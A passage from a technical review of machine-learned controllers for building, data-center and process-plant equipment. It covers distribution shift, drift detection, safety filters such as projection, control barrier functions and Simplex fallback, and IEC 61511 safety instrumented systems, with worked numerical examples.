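Simulators do not always have to be this accurate. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, reports that controllers trained on building models with deliberately wrong thermal properties still controlled temperature effectively. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports that a policy trained in a simulator and then used in a real home in Madrid without further training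 rarely let the temperature leave the comfort range, even though the simulator could not accurately reproduce the heat from sunlight. In simulation, learned voltage control also tolerated errors of up to 20% in the properties of power lines.

In all of these tests, the software had to bring a reading back to a target, and feedback corrects much of the error in such a task. If a room is still cold after an hour, the controller can add more heat. Feedback helps less when the controller has to store heat for an evening price peak, because a shortfall may not show up until the tank runs out.

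### Four kinds of shift

In Darmstadt, conditions already differed from the training data on the first day. Other differences develop while a controller is running, and some are much easier to detect than others.

*New external conditions* are usually the easiest to detect. A chiller plant may have a hotter day than any in its records, or a data center may start hosting AI training. Ullah and colleagues note that AI training can cause abrupt power swings that a facility's models do not represent, and suggest testing whether existing controllers stay stable under them. The learned controller at Yokkaichi handled large seasonal changes and daily changes in feedstock, but its developers have not said whether its simulator included these changes.

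Software can look for new conditions by comparing current readings with the training data. Checking the range of each reading separately is not enough, because ordinary values can form an unusual combination. A standard measure that accounts for this is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where *x* is the current set of readings, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose outdoor temperature and cooling load have a correlation of 0.9 in the data. An afternoon when both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of about 1.5. A cool night with the load 1.5 above average and the temperature 1.5 below has a distance of 6.7, although neither reading is unusual by itself. A large distance is a warning that the records offer little guidance, as in the Texas storm of 2021, but it does not indicate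 what to do instead.

*Equipment can change* while every reading stays in its normal range. Luo and colleagues explain that mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion foul a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years, and that cleaning restores the chiller's efficiency at once. A model therefore has to cope with a slow decline and then a sudden improvement. Software can change too. During Luo and colleagues' trials at two chiller plants, engineers made several changes to the program that turned the learned controller's outputs into equipment commands.

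The sign of altered equipment is a growing prediction error. One way to detect a small but persistent error is to keep a running total,

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+e_t-k)$$

where *e<sub>t</sub>* is the measured value minus the predicted one and *k* is an allowance for ordinary errors. Suppose a fouled exchanger makes the water 0.3 °C warmer than predicted, on average, and *k* is 0.1. The total grows by about 0.2 per reading and passes an alarm threshold of 4 after about 20 readings, or 100 minutes at one every five minutes. If the model retrains every day, however, it may follow the fouling so closely that the alarm never sounds. The control would still be good, but nobody would find out that the exchanger needed cleaning.

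*A misreading sensor* can produce the same kind of error even when the equipment works properly. Luo and colleagues found missing values, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, readings that never changed, and sensors whose units did not match those in the constraints. They made a checklist of the problems from the first plant, so the second was much quicker to prepare. During live control, automatic checks caught many faults, and the software filled short gaps with earlier readings. The team found other faults only by watching the controller closely or after the plant had taken control away from it.

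Slow sensor drift is harder to detect because each reading looks plausible. In the chiller plants, when only one chiller is running, its outlet sensor and the sensor in the main supply pipe measure the same water, so their readings should nearly match. Plotting one against the other revealed errors, and later a sudden jump when staff recalibrated the sensors. Finding out which sensor is wrong takes a third measurement or a calibration check.

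*Data narrowed by past choices* is the hardest problem to detect from plant readings because nothing unusual has to happen. A controller that always runs two pumps on hot days collects no data about running one. In the Indiana house, the learned controller started with a month of logs in which the thermostat setting was mostly constant. It then learned from its own operation, always choosing what seemed best at the time, without experimenting. Its estimate of how much sunlight warms the house drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cools it. The MPC system in the same study learned from a different winter, when the occupants lowered the temperature at night, so its data included a small experiment every evening and morning.

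Mulayim and colleagues also suspect two other causes. The controller planned how much power to use but could send only a temperature setpoint, so the real power sometimes differed greatly from the plan. It also learned from the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump, while the thermostat used a sensor somewhere else. Despite the implausible estimate, the controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint. Part of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, and adjusting for indoor temperature reduces the saving to 8.0%.

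Engineers can look for narrowed data by checking whether past actions varied independently of weather and load. They can also repeat the test from the chiller plants, changing one action in the model to see whether the prediction changes sensibly. The correct change can depend on the load. At those plants, running a second chiller raised energy use at 200 tons and lowered it at 800. Luo and colleagues collected a few dozen relationships like this and combined the test results into one score, which became their main test for deciding whether to deploy a new model. Sometimes a change that improved this score made ordinary prediction error worse, which they accepted because the controller relied on accurate predictions of what its actions would do.

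### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Suppose a cooling plant's true power use, in kilowatts, is 4 times its load plus its pump speed, with both in percent. The old controller always set the pump speed equal to the load, so at 50% the plant used 250 kW. A model would fit the old data with zero error if it set power to 5 times the load, 5 times the pump speed, or 2.5 times the sum of the two.

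The three models disagree when a new controller slows the pump to 40% while the load stays at 50%. They predict savings of 0, 50 and 25 kW, but the real saving is 10 kW. More records from the old controller would not help, because load and pump speed always moved together in those records. The model that predicts no saving ignores pump speed, just as the early networks at the chiller plants ignored their action inputs.

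Training several models and measuring their disagreement gives some protection, but only if the training leads them to different answers. In this example, a common training method that favors small weights would give every linear model a weight of 2.5 on each input. Ten such models would all predict a saving of 25 kW, two and a half times the real one, and their agreement would make the prediction seem reliable. Neural networks vary more, but they can also agree on a wrong prediction.

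Disagreement among the models is an even weaker guide when a sensor is faulty. If the water is at 10 °C but the sensor reads 7 °C, the models receive an input similar to their training data, and they may all produce the right output for water at 7 °C. An uncertainty estimate based on that reading cannot show that the reading is wrong.

### Does performance decline in the field?

In their September 2026 review of AI for data-center energy, Ullah and colleagues write that researchers have observed controllers degrading in the field as conditions changed. They make this claim in one clause and don't say how large the decline was. They cite *From Simulation to Reality* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, whose subtitle describes a study of reinforcement-learning control in "operational building environments", so the citation does not establish that learned controllers have degraded in data centers.

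Earlier work on buildings makes it plausible that a controller's performance will decline as conditions move away from its training data. In *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings*, Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020) compared a fixed policy with one that kept learning, using a data-driven test environment for large buildings on their university campus. The fixed policy became significantly worse over time, while the policy that kept learning adjusted to changes in weather and building use.

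The Darmstadt result shows that a policy did worse on the plant than in its simulator, but three days are too short to show this kind of decline. To measure it, an operator would have to leave a policy unchanged for a year or more and regularly switch back to the old controller for comparison. Otherwise, the effects of a hot summer or a worn compressor could be mistaken for a failing policy.

### The public record of failures

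Published trials describe many small failures. The Darmstadt network delivered water that was too cool, and the Indiana house was uncomfortable at times. At the chiller plants, bad data sometimes caused the building system to take over from the learned controller. Mulayim and colleagues also cite a test in a commercial building in which controller failures often came from communication errors rather than the algorithms. These failures caused discomfort, wasted energy or a return to conventional control, and none of the accounts describes damaged equipment or an outage.

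Research papers on these controllers are a poor place to look for serious failures. Most come from the people who built or tested the controller, and they cover planned trials on equipment chosen partly because mistakes on it have minor consequences. A wrecked compressor or a blackout would be more likely to appear in an incident database, a grid operator's outage report or a process-safety investigation. We can't infer what those records contain from the lack of damage in research papers.

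If a thorough search of those records turned up few cases, the main reason might be that few learned controllers are running. Khabbazi and colleagues found that only 4% of 2,892 papers on MPC and RL for heating and cooling focused on field demonstrations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which 11% of RL studies reached real buildings. The published field tests of RL in homes that Mulayim and colleagues knew of before the Indiana trial totaled 43 days.

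A short list of known failures would prove little. Suppose 50 learned controllers have each run for two years with no reported serious failure. At 95% confidence, those 100 controller-years are still compatible with a rate as high as one failure every 33 controller-years. If only one failure in five becomes public, the rate could be as high as one every seven controller-years. Either rate could be unacceptable for a plant that expects to operate for decades.

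Underreporting on that scale is quite possible. Whether a company must report an accident generally depends on the harm, such as an injury, a toxic release or a loss of supply, and not on the type of controller involved. If a data center overheats for an hour or a plant spoils a batch, the operator may have no reason to tell anyone outside the company. Even when investigators examine a failure, they may trace it to a worn bearing without asking whether a learned controller had been changing the pump's speed every five minutes.

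A short list of known accidents would be evidence that learned controllers do not often cause disasters, because explosions and regional blackouts are hard to hide. It would not show that they are as safe as conventional control, which has run far more dangerous processes for far longer. A single accident would not necessarily show that learned control was at fault, since a broken sensor can also make a PID controller act wrongly.

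Counts of smaller events would be more informative, because such events happen often enough to compare. An operator could report how many times per thousand hours a fallback controller took over, a reading left its permitted range or a person switched the software off. It could also report the same figures for the old controls, where they apply. Lademann and colleagues describe the Darmstadt fallback in detail but do not say how often it took over.

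## Software limits on a learned controller's actions

A fallback controller takes over after the monitoring software finds a problem. Other software limits work earlier, correcting or blocking a command before it reaches the equipment. They apply at every decision, whatever the policy has learned, unlike the more common method of adding a penalty to the reward.

### Why penalties are not limits

A penalty lowers the policy's score when a reading goes past a limit. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that the policy has to break the limit many times before training links the penalty to the actions that caused it. These violations are harmless in a simulator but overheat servers in a data center.

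Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, measured how often, and by how much, a policy broke a temperature limit while learning to cool a simulated data center. The air in the hot zone had to stay at or below 32 °C. The policy learned for 50 days, making a decision every 15 minutes. In the worst setting, it broke the limit more than 1,000 times, in about a fifth of its decisions. Some violations went more than 15 °C over the limit, even with a target temperature of only 21 °C.

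A trained policy may still break the limit if the energy saving adds more to its reward than the penalty subtracts. The Jiangsu voltage agent's reward had this weakness. Raising the penalty helps, but nobody can be sure that it is high enough for every situation.

### Fixed bounds and rate limits

The simplest limit restricts the command itself. In the occupied house described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, software blocked any thermostat setpoint below 17 °C, whichever controller proposed it.

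A rate limit restricts how far a command can move at once. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, use both kinds of limit in a controller for the chilled-water valves of a hotel's air-conditioning units. Every five minutes, the software calculates

$$\bar a_t=\operatorname{clip}\bigl(\bar a_{t-1}+\operatorname{clip}(a_t-\bar a_{t-1},\,-10,\,10),\ 0,\ 100\bigr)$$

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the valve opening that the policy proposes, in percent, *ā<sub>t−1</sub>* is the last command the valve received, and "clip" replaces a number outside the stated range with the nearest end of the range. If the valve is at 40% and the policy proposes 90%, the valve moves to 50%. Reaching 90% would take at least 25 minutes. The last command counts no matter which controller issued it, so the valve doesn't jump when the learned controller takes over.

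These limits guarantee that no command falls outside 0–100% or moves the valve more than 10 points in a cycle. The guarantee holds without a model of the building, as long as the limiting code works and no other program writes to the valve afterwards. But it covers only the command, so the room can still get too hot. A rate limit can also do harm in an emergency, because a closed valve would take 50 minutes to open fully.

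The hotel controller is unusual because its policy is designed to keep changing. Each night, a computer in the building trains a new version on recorded operation and tests it on data from Sundays that were not used in training. The software can then replace the old version without a restart. Training cannot change the bounds because they have no learnable parameters.

Fixed bounds do little to stop a policy that gradually goes wrong. When Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of records, the first version of the nightly learner drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's valve positions. The rate limit would have let the valve move that far in 25 to 45 minutes. The team therefore added a training term that keeps each new policy close to the one in use.

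The software also demotes a unit to shadow mode when the measured rate of violations reaches 60%. If these are comfort violations, as seems likely, a room could be uncomfortable half the time without triggering the demotion.

So far both versions of the controller have run only in shadow mode. The earlier version, which has a fixed policy, has produced proposals for 104 units since September 19, 2026. The rate limit seldom changed these proposals much, but there is no measured effect on comfort or energy yet.

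### Projection to the nearest allowed action

To limit a temperature, the software has to predict how each command will affect it. Suppose a room is at 26.0 °C and must not exceed 27.0 °C. The servers add 2 °C per time step, and each percentage point of fan speed *u* removes 0.05 °C, so the model predicts

$$T_{\text{next}}=26+2-0.05\,u$$

The learned controller proposes a fan speed of 15%, at which the predicted temperature is 27.25 °C. Projection replaces this proposal with 20%, the nearest command that meets the limit.

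With several commands at once, the same idea becomes a small optimization problem:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad b+g^\top a\le C$$

Here *a*<sub>prop</sub> is the proposed action, *C* is the limit, *b* is the predicted reading when all commands are zero, and *g* contains the effect of each command. Dalal and colleagues use the present reading for *b* and train a neural network to estimate *g* from the state of the plant. If only one limit applies at a time, the answer takes a few lines of code:

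$$a^*=a_{\text{prop}}-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{b+g^\top a_{\text{prop}}-C}{g^\top g}\right)$$

For the room, *b* is 28 and *g* is −0.05, so λ is 0.25/0.0025 = 100 and the fan speed is 15 + 100 × 0.05 = 20%. If the proposal already meets the limit, λ is zero and the layer does not change it.

Dalal and colleagues recorded no limit violations during training in simulated tasks that involved steering an object inside a bounded area. Their method assumes that a command's effect is roughly linear and appears within a few steps. They set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries because a moving object can't stop instantly. To fit the model, they first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which few plants could allow.

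There may also be no allowed action. If the servers in the example added 7 °C per step, the room would reach 28 °C even with the fan at full speed. Engineers have to decide in advance what the software should do in that case. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that favors actions with lower predicted peak harm, without switching to a separate recovery controller. The filter's guarantee holds only to within the errors in what it has learned.

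### When the model is wrong

Now suppose dirt has fouled the cooling coil, so that each percentage point of fan speed removes only 0.03 °C. The constraint layer still uses the figure for a clean coil, so it sets the fan to 20% and the room reaches 27.4 °C instead of 27.0 °C.

A safety margin helps, but it has to be large enough. With a planned limit of 26.5 °C, the layer sets the fan to 30% and the room still reaches 27.1 °C. Staying at 27.0 °C would take a fan speed of 33.3%, which requires a planned limit of about 26.3 °C. Always allowing for this much fouling would waste energy when the system is clean. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of speed, so running at 33.3% takes more than four times as much power as running at 20%.

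New temperature readings correct part of the error. At 27.4 °C the layer raises the fan to 48%, but this is too little, and the room reaches 28.0 °C. If the heat load stays the same, the temperature settles at about 28.3 °C with the original limit and 27.8 °C with the margin. The offset is permanent because the layer uses the same wrong estimate of the fan's effect at every step. A PID controller's integral term or a new estimate would remove it.

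Getting the direction of an effect wrong is worse than getting its size wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that model mismatch can cause projection to correct actions in an inconsistent direction. For example, a model fitted in winter may predict that more outside air always cools the room. On a hot afternoon, a layer using that model would respond to a warm room by bringing in more hot air.

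Wang and colleagues' study of several models in a simulated data center is best known for reducing violations by 94.5% to 99% compared with a penalty in the reward. The full comparison is more informative because it includes limits that did not work well. The counts below are calculated from the study's ratios, with the penalty method set to 100. "Large violation" means the size that a quarter of the violations exceeded.

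| Method | Violations, chilled-water cooling | Violations, direct refrigerant cooling | Large violation, respectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 100 | 100 | 14.5 and 9.1 °C |
| Full cooling after a violation | about 70 | about 65 | 7.6 and 8.0 °C |
| Projection, linear model | about 100 | about 110 | 2.3 and 2.7 °C |
| Correction, steady-state physics | about 90 | about 140 | 1.5 and 2.4 °C |
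| Correction, physics of changing temperature | 1 | 5.5 | 0.8 and 1.0 °C |

Projection with a linear model broke the limit about as often as the penalty did. Its violations were much smaller, probably because the layer allowed predictions right up to the limit, where a slight error would cross it. The temperature rise across the servers is inversely proportional to airflow, so a linear model fits well only over a narrow range. The steady-state model includes this inverse relationship but assumes that the temperature settles within each 15-minute period. The most successful model also calculates how the temperature changes during the period.

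Like Meta's simulator, the physics-based model could handle conditions missing from its data, so it needed only ordinary records from the old controller. A neural network trained on the same records predicted unsafe conditions poorly. Its average error fell below 0.5 °C only after training on data from random actions, including the unsafe states the limit is supposed to prevent.

In a further simulation, Wang and colleagues used the recorded load of 4,000 real servers. The penalty method broke the limit 3,446 times, while a version of the physics-based method that also allowed for the fastest recorded load increase broke it 18 times. This version reduced the data center's power use by 25.7% compared with the simulator's built-in controller, slightly less than the penalty method's 28.2%. Wang and colleagues say that guaranteeing zero violations is difficult because the load is random, and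 they suggest a standby cooling unit as a last defense.

The model also used one temperature for the whole room, so a single rack could overheat while the average stayed within the limit. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to uneven temperatures. Full airflow simulations were too slow for this, so the researchers built a faster approximation from the simulations' results. In their evaluation, the extended method used 14% less power than PID control.

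### Testing actions in a digital twin

A detailed simulator can replace the simple prediction model. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba that tests each action in a digital twin of the data center. Several trained policies each propose an action. The twin simulates the results, and the software projects any unsafe action back into the safe range. The software then selects the best action, which an expert can review before the data center carries it out.

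Zhang and colleagues tested the policies in a digital twin of a real data center rather than in the data center itself. The best policy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and kept the servers' air within the required limits of 18–27 °C and 30–60% humidity throughout the evaluation. They calibrated the twin with field data, and its average errors were between 0.5% and 2.9% for six quantities, including return-air temperature and chiller power. The six do not include the temperature of the air entering the servers, to which the temperature limit applies.

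Zhang and colleagues used the same twin to train the policies, select the best ones and produce the final results. If the twin overestimates the effect of a fan, the error affects all three stages. Testing in a twin is still valuable because it can show that a command will overheat a room an hour later, which a one-step projection would miss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs validation across a range of large, real data centers.

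### Control barrier functions

Projection in its basic form only asks whether the next reading will be within the limit. A control barrier function also restricts how quickly the plant may approach the limit. Engineers define a function *h* of the plant's state *x* that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the boundary. For the room, *h* = 27 − *T*. In the form given in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), each command *u* must satisfy

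$$\nabla h(x)^\top\bigl(f(x)+B(x)\,u\bigr)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, where *f* describes how the plant changes by itself and *B* describes the effect of the commands. *h* can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at all at the boundary. The filter selects the command closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the condition. If the plant starts in the safe set, it then never leaves it, a property called forward invariance.

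For control in steps, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a condition that for a safe state amounts to

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-s)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<s\le 1$$

At 26.0 °C, the room has a margin of 1 °C. With *s* at 1, the temperature may rise by the whole margin in one step, so the filter sets the fan to 20%, as projection does. If the learned controller keeps proposing 15%, the filter has to double the fan speed to 40% at the next step to hold the room at 27.0 °C. With *s* at 0.5, the temperature may rise by only half the remaining margin at each step, so the filter sets the fan to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%, approaching 40%. The smaller changes in speed are easier on the equipment, but the fan uses more energy at the start.

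The guarantee depends on an accurate model and correct readings, so fouling breaks it too. At 30% fouling, the room reaches 27.1 °C, above the 27.0 °C limit. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a plant subject to disturbances stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. In practice, the guaranteed limit could be 27.3 °C instead of 27.0 °C.

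Every state that counts as safe must also have at least one allowed command. Suppose a backup chiller takes 20 minutes to start. If a room is at 26.9 °C and warming fast, it is still within the limit, but there may be no command that can keep it there. The function *h* therefore has to account for the rate of warming as well as the temperature, and finding a suitable function is generally difficult for a complicated plant. Keeping the plant within its limits also doesn't guarantee good control. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that adding the filter does not, in general, preserve the original controller's ability to bring the plant to a stable target.

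### Rejecting doubtful actions

Some systems also reject actions whose results are hard to predict, as Google's data-center controller did. At the chiller plants run with Trane, the software kept an action only if the average prediction μ plus one standard deviation σ was within the limit. If the real outcome follows a normal distribution with that average and spread, an action exactly at this threshold has a 16% chance of breaking the limit. Using two standard deviations reduces this to 2.3%. Without assuming a normal distribution, a general result called Cantelli's inequality gives

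$$P(\text{outcome}\ge\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

which is 50% for one standard deviation and 20% for two.

These probabilities are correct only if σ measures the real uncertainty, which an ensemble can underestimate. Suppose ten models of the room were all trained on records made before the coil was fouled, and their estimates of the fan's effect average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.002. The rule then allows any fan speed of at least 20.8%, and the room still reaches about 27.4 °C.

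Another check compares a proposed action with past operation. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) applied this check to a year of records from the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge. For each ten-minute interval, a model estimated how much power small changes in coolant temperature and flow would have saved. Fixed rules kept every flow at 90% or more of its actual value and capped the coolant temperature. Further checks prevented rapid switching and accepted a change only if conditions were within the central 98% of the training data and the estimated savings were large enough to distinguish from the model's error.

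Estimated savings for the year were 82.1 MWh with the fixed rules alone and with savings capped at the energy that the model classed as excess. After the further checks, the estimate was 13.4 MWh, from actions in only 3.6% of the intervals. At first sight, the further checks removed more than four-fifths of the savings.

However, much of the larger figure may never have been achievable savings. Jadhav and Liu counted all power use above the model's prediction as excess and ignored use below it, so prediction errors add up instead of canceling. Half the model's average error, summed over the 8,300 hours of records, is about 86 MWh, close to the 85.2 MWh of excess they found. The stricter checks may therefore have removed more prediction error than real savings. Nobody has tried the changes on the live cooling system, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining 13.4 MWh could actually be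 saved.

### Simplex and the trusted fallback

The Simplex architecture switches between controllers rather than repairing a bad action. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first developed it to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which one to use. Google's automatic failover works similarly.

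The monitor has to switch while the trusted controller can still prevent harm. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define a recoverable region *R* for this purpose. If *f* gives the plant's next state, β is the trusted controller and *U* is the set of unsafe states, then

$$s\in R\ \Rightarrow\ f(s,\beta(s))\in R,\qquad R\cap U=\varnothing$$

From any state in *R*, the trusted controller can keep the plant in *R*. The monitor switches to the trusted controller when the learned controller's next action would take the plant outside *R*. For a rover whose trusted controller only brakes, the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is speed and *a* is the maximum deceleration. At 2 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s², the rover needs 2 meters to stop, so the monitor must switch before an obstacle is that close.

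If the monitor used the faulty room model, it would approve a fan speed of 20% and the room would overheat. A more cautious method, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes as common, shrinks the recoverable region by the most the plant can change in one step. Suppose the trusted controller runs the fan at full speed. Even with a fouled coil, the fan removes 3 °C per step while the servers add 2 °C, so the room cools from any starting temperature up to 27 °C. The learned controller can warm the room by at most 2 °C in one step, by stopping the fan. The monitor should therefore switch to the trusted controller whenever the room is above 25 °C. At 26.0 °C, the trusted controller would already be running the fan, and the room would cool to 25.0 °C in one step.

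This works without an accurate estimate of the fan's effect, as long as full speed removes more heat than the servers add and the temperature sensor reads correctly. But the learned controller can never run the room between 25 and 27 °C, where it might save the most energy.

The fallback method in the Singapore study had no such margin. It applied maximum cooling only after the room had become unsafe, so its many violations are weak evidence against a Simplex system that switches before that point.

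Switching between the two controllers can cause sudden changes, which *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) tries to avoid by blending their outputs. Another problem is that in the traditional design, the trusted controller stays active permanently after a switch. Phan and colleagues return control to the learned controller only when the plant is well away from the switching boundary, or when a simulation predicts no new switch in the near future. Without these conditions, the two controllers could keep replacing each other every few minutes.

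The team also retrains the learned controller while the trusted one is running the plant. In an experiment on balancing a simulated pendulum, they compared two ways of training a policy with a software limit in place. In one, the software replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained the policy only on the safe action. In the other, it blocked the unrecoverable action and penalized the policy for proposing it. In 1,000 test runs without the limit, policies trained the first way proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained the second way never did.

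A penalty is therefore useful alongside a limit. The limit protects the equipment during training, and the penalty trains the policy not to depend on the limit. A policy whose unsafe actions were corrected but never penalized during training may look safe until someone disables the correction or the model used to make it becomes inaccurate.

The Simplex guarantee also requires the protective software to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the trusted controller and the monitor must both execute correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating-system fault that crashes either one can leave the plant unprotected. Checks running on the same computer cannot remove that risk, which is one reason hazardous plants also have independent shutdown hardware.

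## Safety instrumented systems and emergency shutdown

The software limits on a learned controller usually share a computer, a process model or a sensor with the controller. Hazardous plants therefore have a further layer, the safety instrumented system (SIS), which has to work when all of these fail. The main SIS standard in the process industries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first edition, IEC (2003), contained the main rules on separation, reliability and testing. The set of standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contains the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment.

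### From flow sensor to fuel valve

A fired heater illustrates how an SIS works. It heats a liquid by sending it through tubes in a firebox, and if the flow drops too low, the tubes can overheat, melt and burst. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, explains in a podcast on IEC 61511 that a burst tube carrying water causes only minor equipment damage. But in an oil refinery, the tubes may hold hydrogen, hydrocarbons and toxic hydrogen sulfide at more than 1,000 psi (about 70 bar), and a burst could kill people.

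The SIS protects against this with a safety instrumented function, a chain of equipment with one task. A sensor measures the flow through the tubes, and a logic solver, a computer built for safety use, compares the reading with a fixed trip point. If the flow is below the trip point, the logic solver cuts the power to valves on the fuel line, springs push the valves shut, and the flame goes out. In electrical equipment, a circuit breaker takes the place of the valves.

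Because these valves need power to stay open, a cut cable or a power failure also stops the fuel. For parts that do not move to a safe position when they lose power, IEC requires a backup supply and a way to detect the power loss. It also normally requires an emergency-stop button or similar device that operates the valves without going through the logic solver.

All this equipment is separate from ordinary control because a failure of ordinary control often starts the emergency. Suppose the control loop and the trip used the same flow sensor, and that sensor stuck at a reading above the real flow. The loop would reduce the flow further, and the trip would not act because the reading was still normal. IEC allows such sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

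Separation also protects the safety logic from changes made elsewhere. Engineers adjust control systems often, and some learned controllers retrain every day. If a program shares hardware with a safety function and could interfere with it, the IEC treats the program as part of the SIS, and the program must meet the requirements for the most demanding function on that hardware. Those requirements would be hard to meet with a neural network, which is a strong reason to keep it on the control side. The two sides may still exchange data if this does not compromise the safety functions.

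Separate equipment can still fail for a shared reason, known as a common cause. IEC gives the example of a deposit that could block both the relief valves and the SIS sensors. Suppose two flow sensors each fail on 1% of demands. If the failures were independent, both would fail together on 0.01% of demands. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both sensors, they fail together on about 0.11% of demands, eleven times as often. IEC therefore tells designers to consider diversity and physical distance as well as separation.

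### Safety integrity levels

Safety integrity levels (SILs) use two scales, one for functions that rarely have to act and another for those that act often or all the time.

| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Factor by which the function reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
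| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industries. The IEC recommends avoiding them, if necessary by redesigning the process or adding other layers of protection, because the reliability they require is hard to achieve and maintain.

IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, draws the line between low demand and high demand at one demand a year. The two scales are necessary because a safety function can be broken for months without anyone noticing. A fuel valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until someone tests it or the heater needs it. If such hidden faults occur at a rate λ and staff test the function at intervals of *T*, the average probability of failure is approximately

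$$\text{PFD}\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

Suppose the heater's trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the probability of failure is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. If staff tested the trip only every two years, the probability would be 0.01, and the function would drop to SIL 1.

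Now suppose the trip has to act every month. If it develops a hidden fault, an emergency will probably occur before the next yearly test. The trip develops only 0.01 faults a year, and each can cause at most one accident before repair, so they can't cause more than 0.01 accidents a year. Multiplying 12 demands by 0.005 gives 0.06, which is too high. For frequent demands, the useful figure is therefore the fault rate, here about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. The same equipment meets SIL 2 if it rarely has to act, but only SIL 1 if a poor controller makes it act every month.

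These calculations work best for random hardware faults. The IEC acknowledges that engineers can use only judgment to assess many systematic causes of failure, such as design errors.

### How reliable ordinary control may be

Under IEC 61511, if a control system does not meet the standard, engineers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. Kenexis calls this probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard and confirms that the current edition keeps it. The limit is at the upper edge of the SIL 1 band for continuous use, so anyone who claims a lower failure rate is in effect claiming a safety-rated controller and has to design it as one.

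In a safety analysis, engineers cannot claim that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 11 years, even if it does. This limit applies to PID loops and learned controllers alike, and engineers still need evidence that a learned controller is that good. If dangerous failures occur at random, they would need about 30 years of operation without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1 a year. The four years at Yokkaichi are far too short for that, and combining the records of several plants would help only if they all ran the same policy.

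The second limit is on how much engineers may rely on the ordinary control system for protection. When flow through a heater drops, the control system in many plants first turns the burner down to a minimum flame, which prevents tube damage and avoids a full shutdown. According to Kenexis, engineers may count such an action as reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most. The equipment must be reliable enough to justify that factor, and the plant must document the action, test it regularly and protect it from tampering and uncontrolled changes. The action must also be independent of whatever started the problem.

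Independence is hard to achieve inside one control system. In the heater example, the system may contain the flow loop that failed, the alarm that warns the operator and the logic that turns the burner down to minimum flame. According to Kenexis, the standard allows two such items per accident scenario because a limit of one was considered too strict. If the failed loop and the alarm are those two, the burner logic gets no credit. The same applies to software limits on a learned controller that runs in the DCS. They may prevent many accidents, but analysts may have to leave them out of the analysis.

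Kenexis also says that a standby DCS computer does not count as redundancy. The standby helps if the first computer breaks, but it runs the same control program and would make the same mistake. A second copy of a learned policy would also repeat the first copy's mistakes.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

Layer-of-protection analysis combines these figures. It multiplies the frequency of the starting event by the probability that each independent protection fails:

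$$f_{\text{accident}}=f_{\text{start}}\times p_1\times p_2\times\cdots$$

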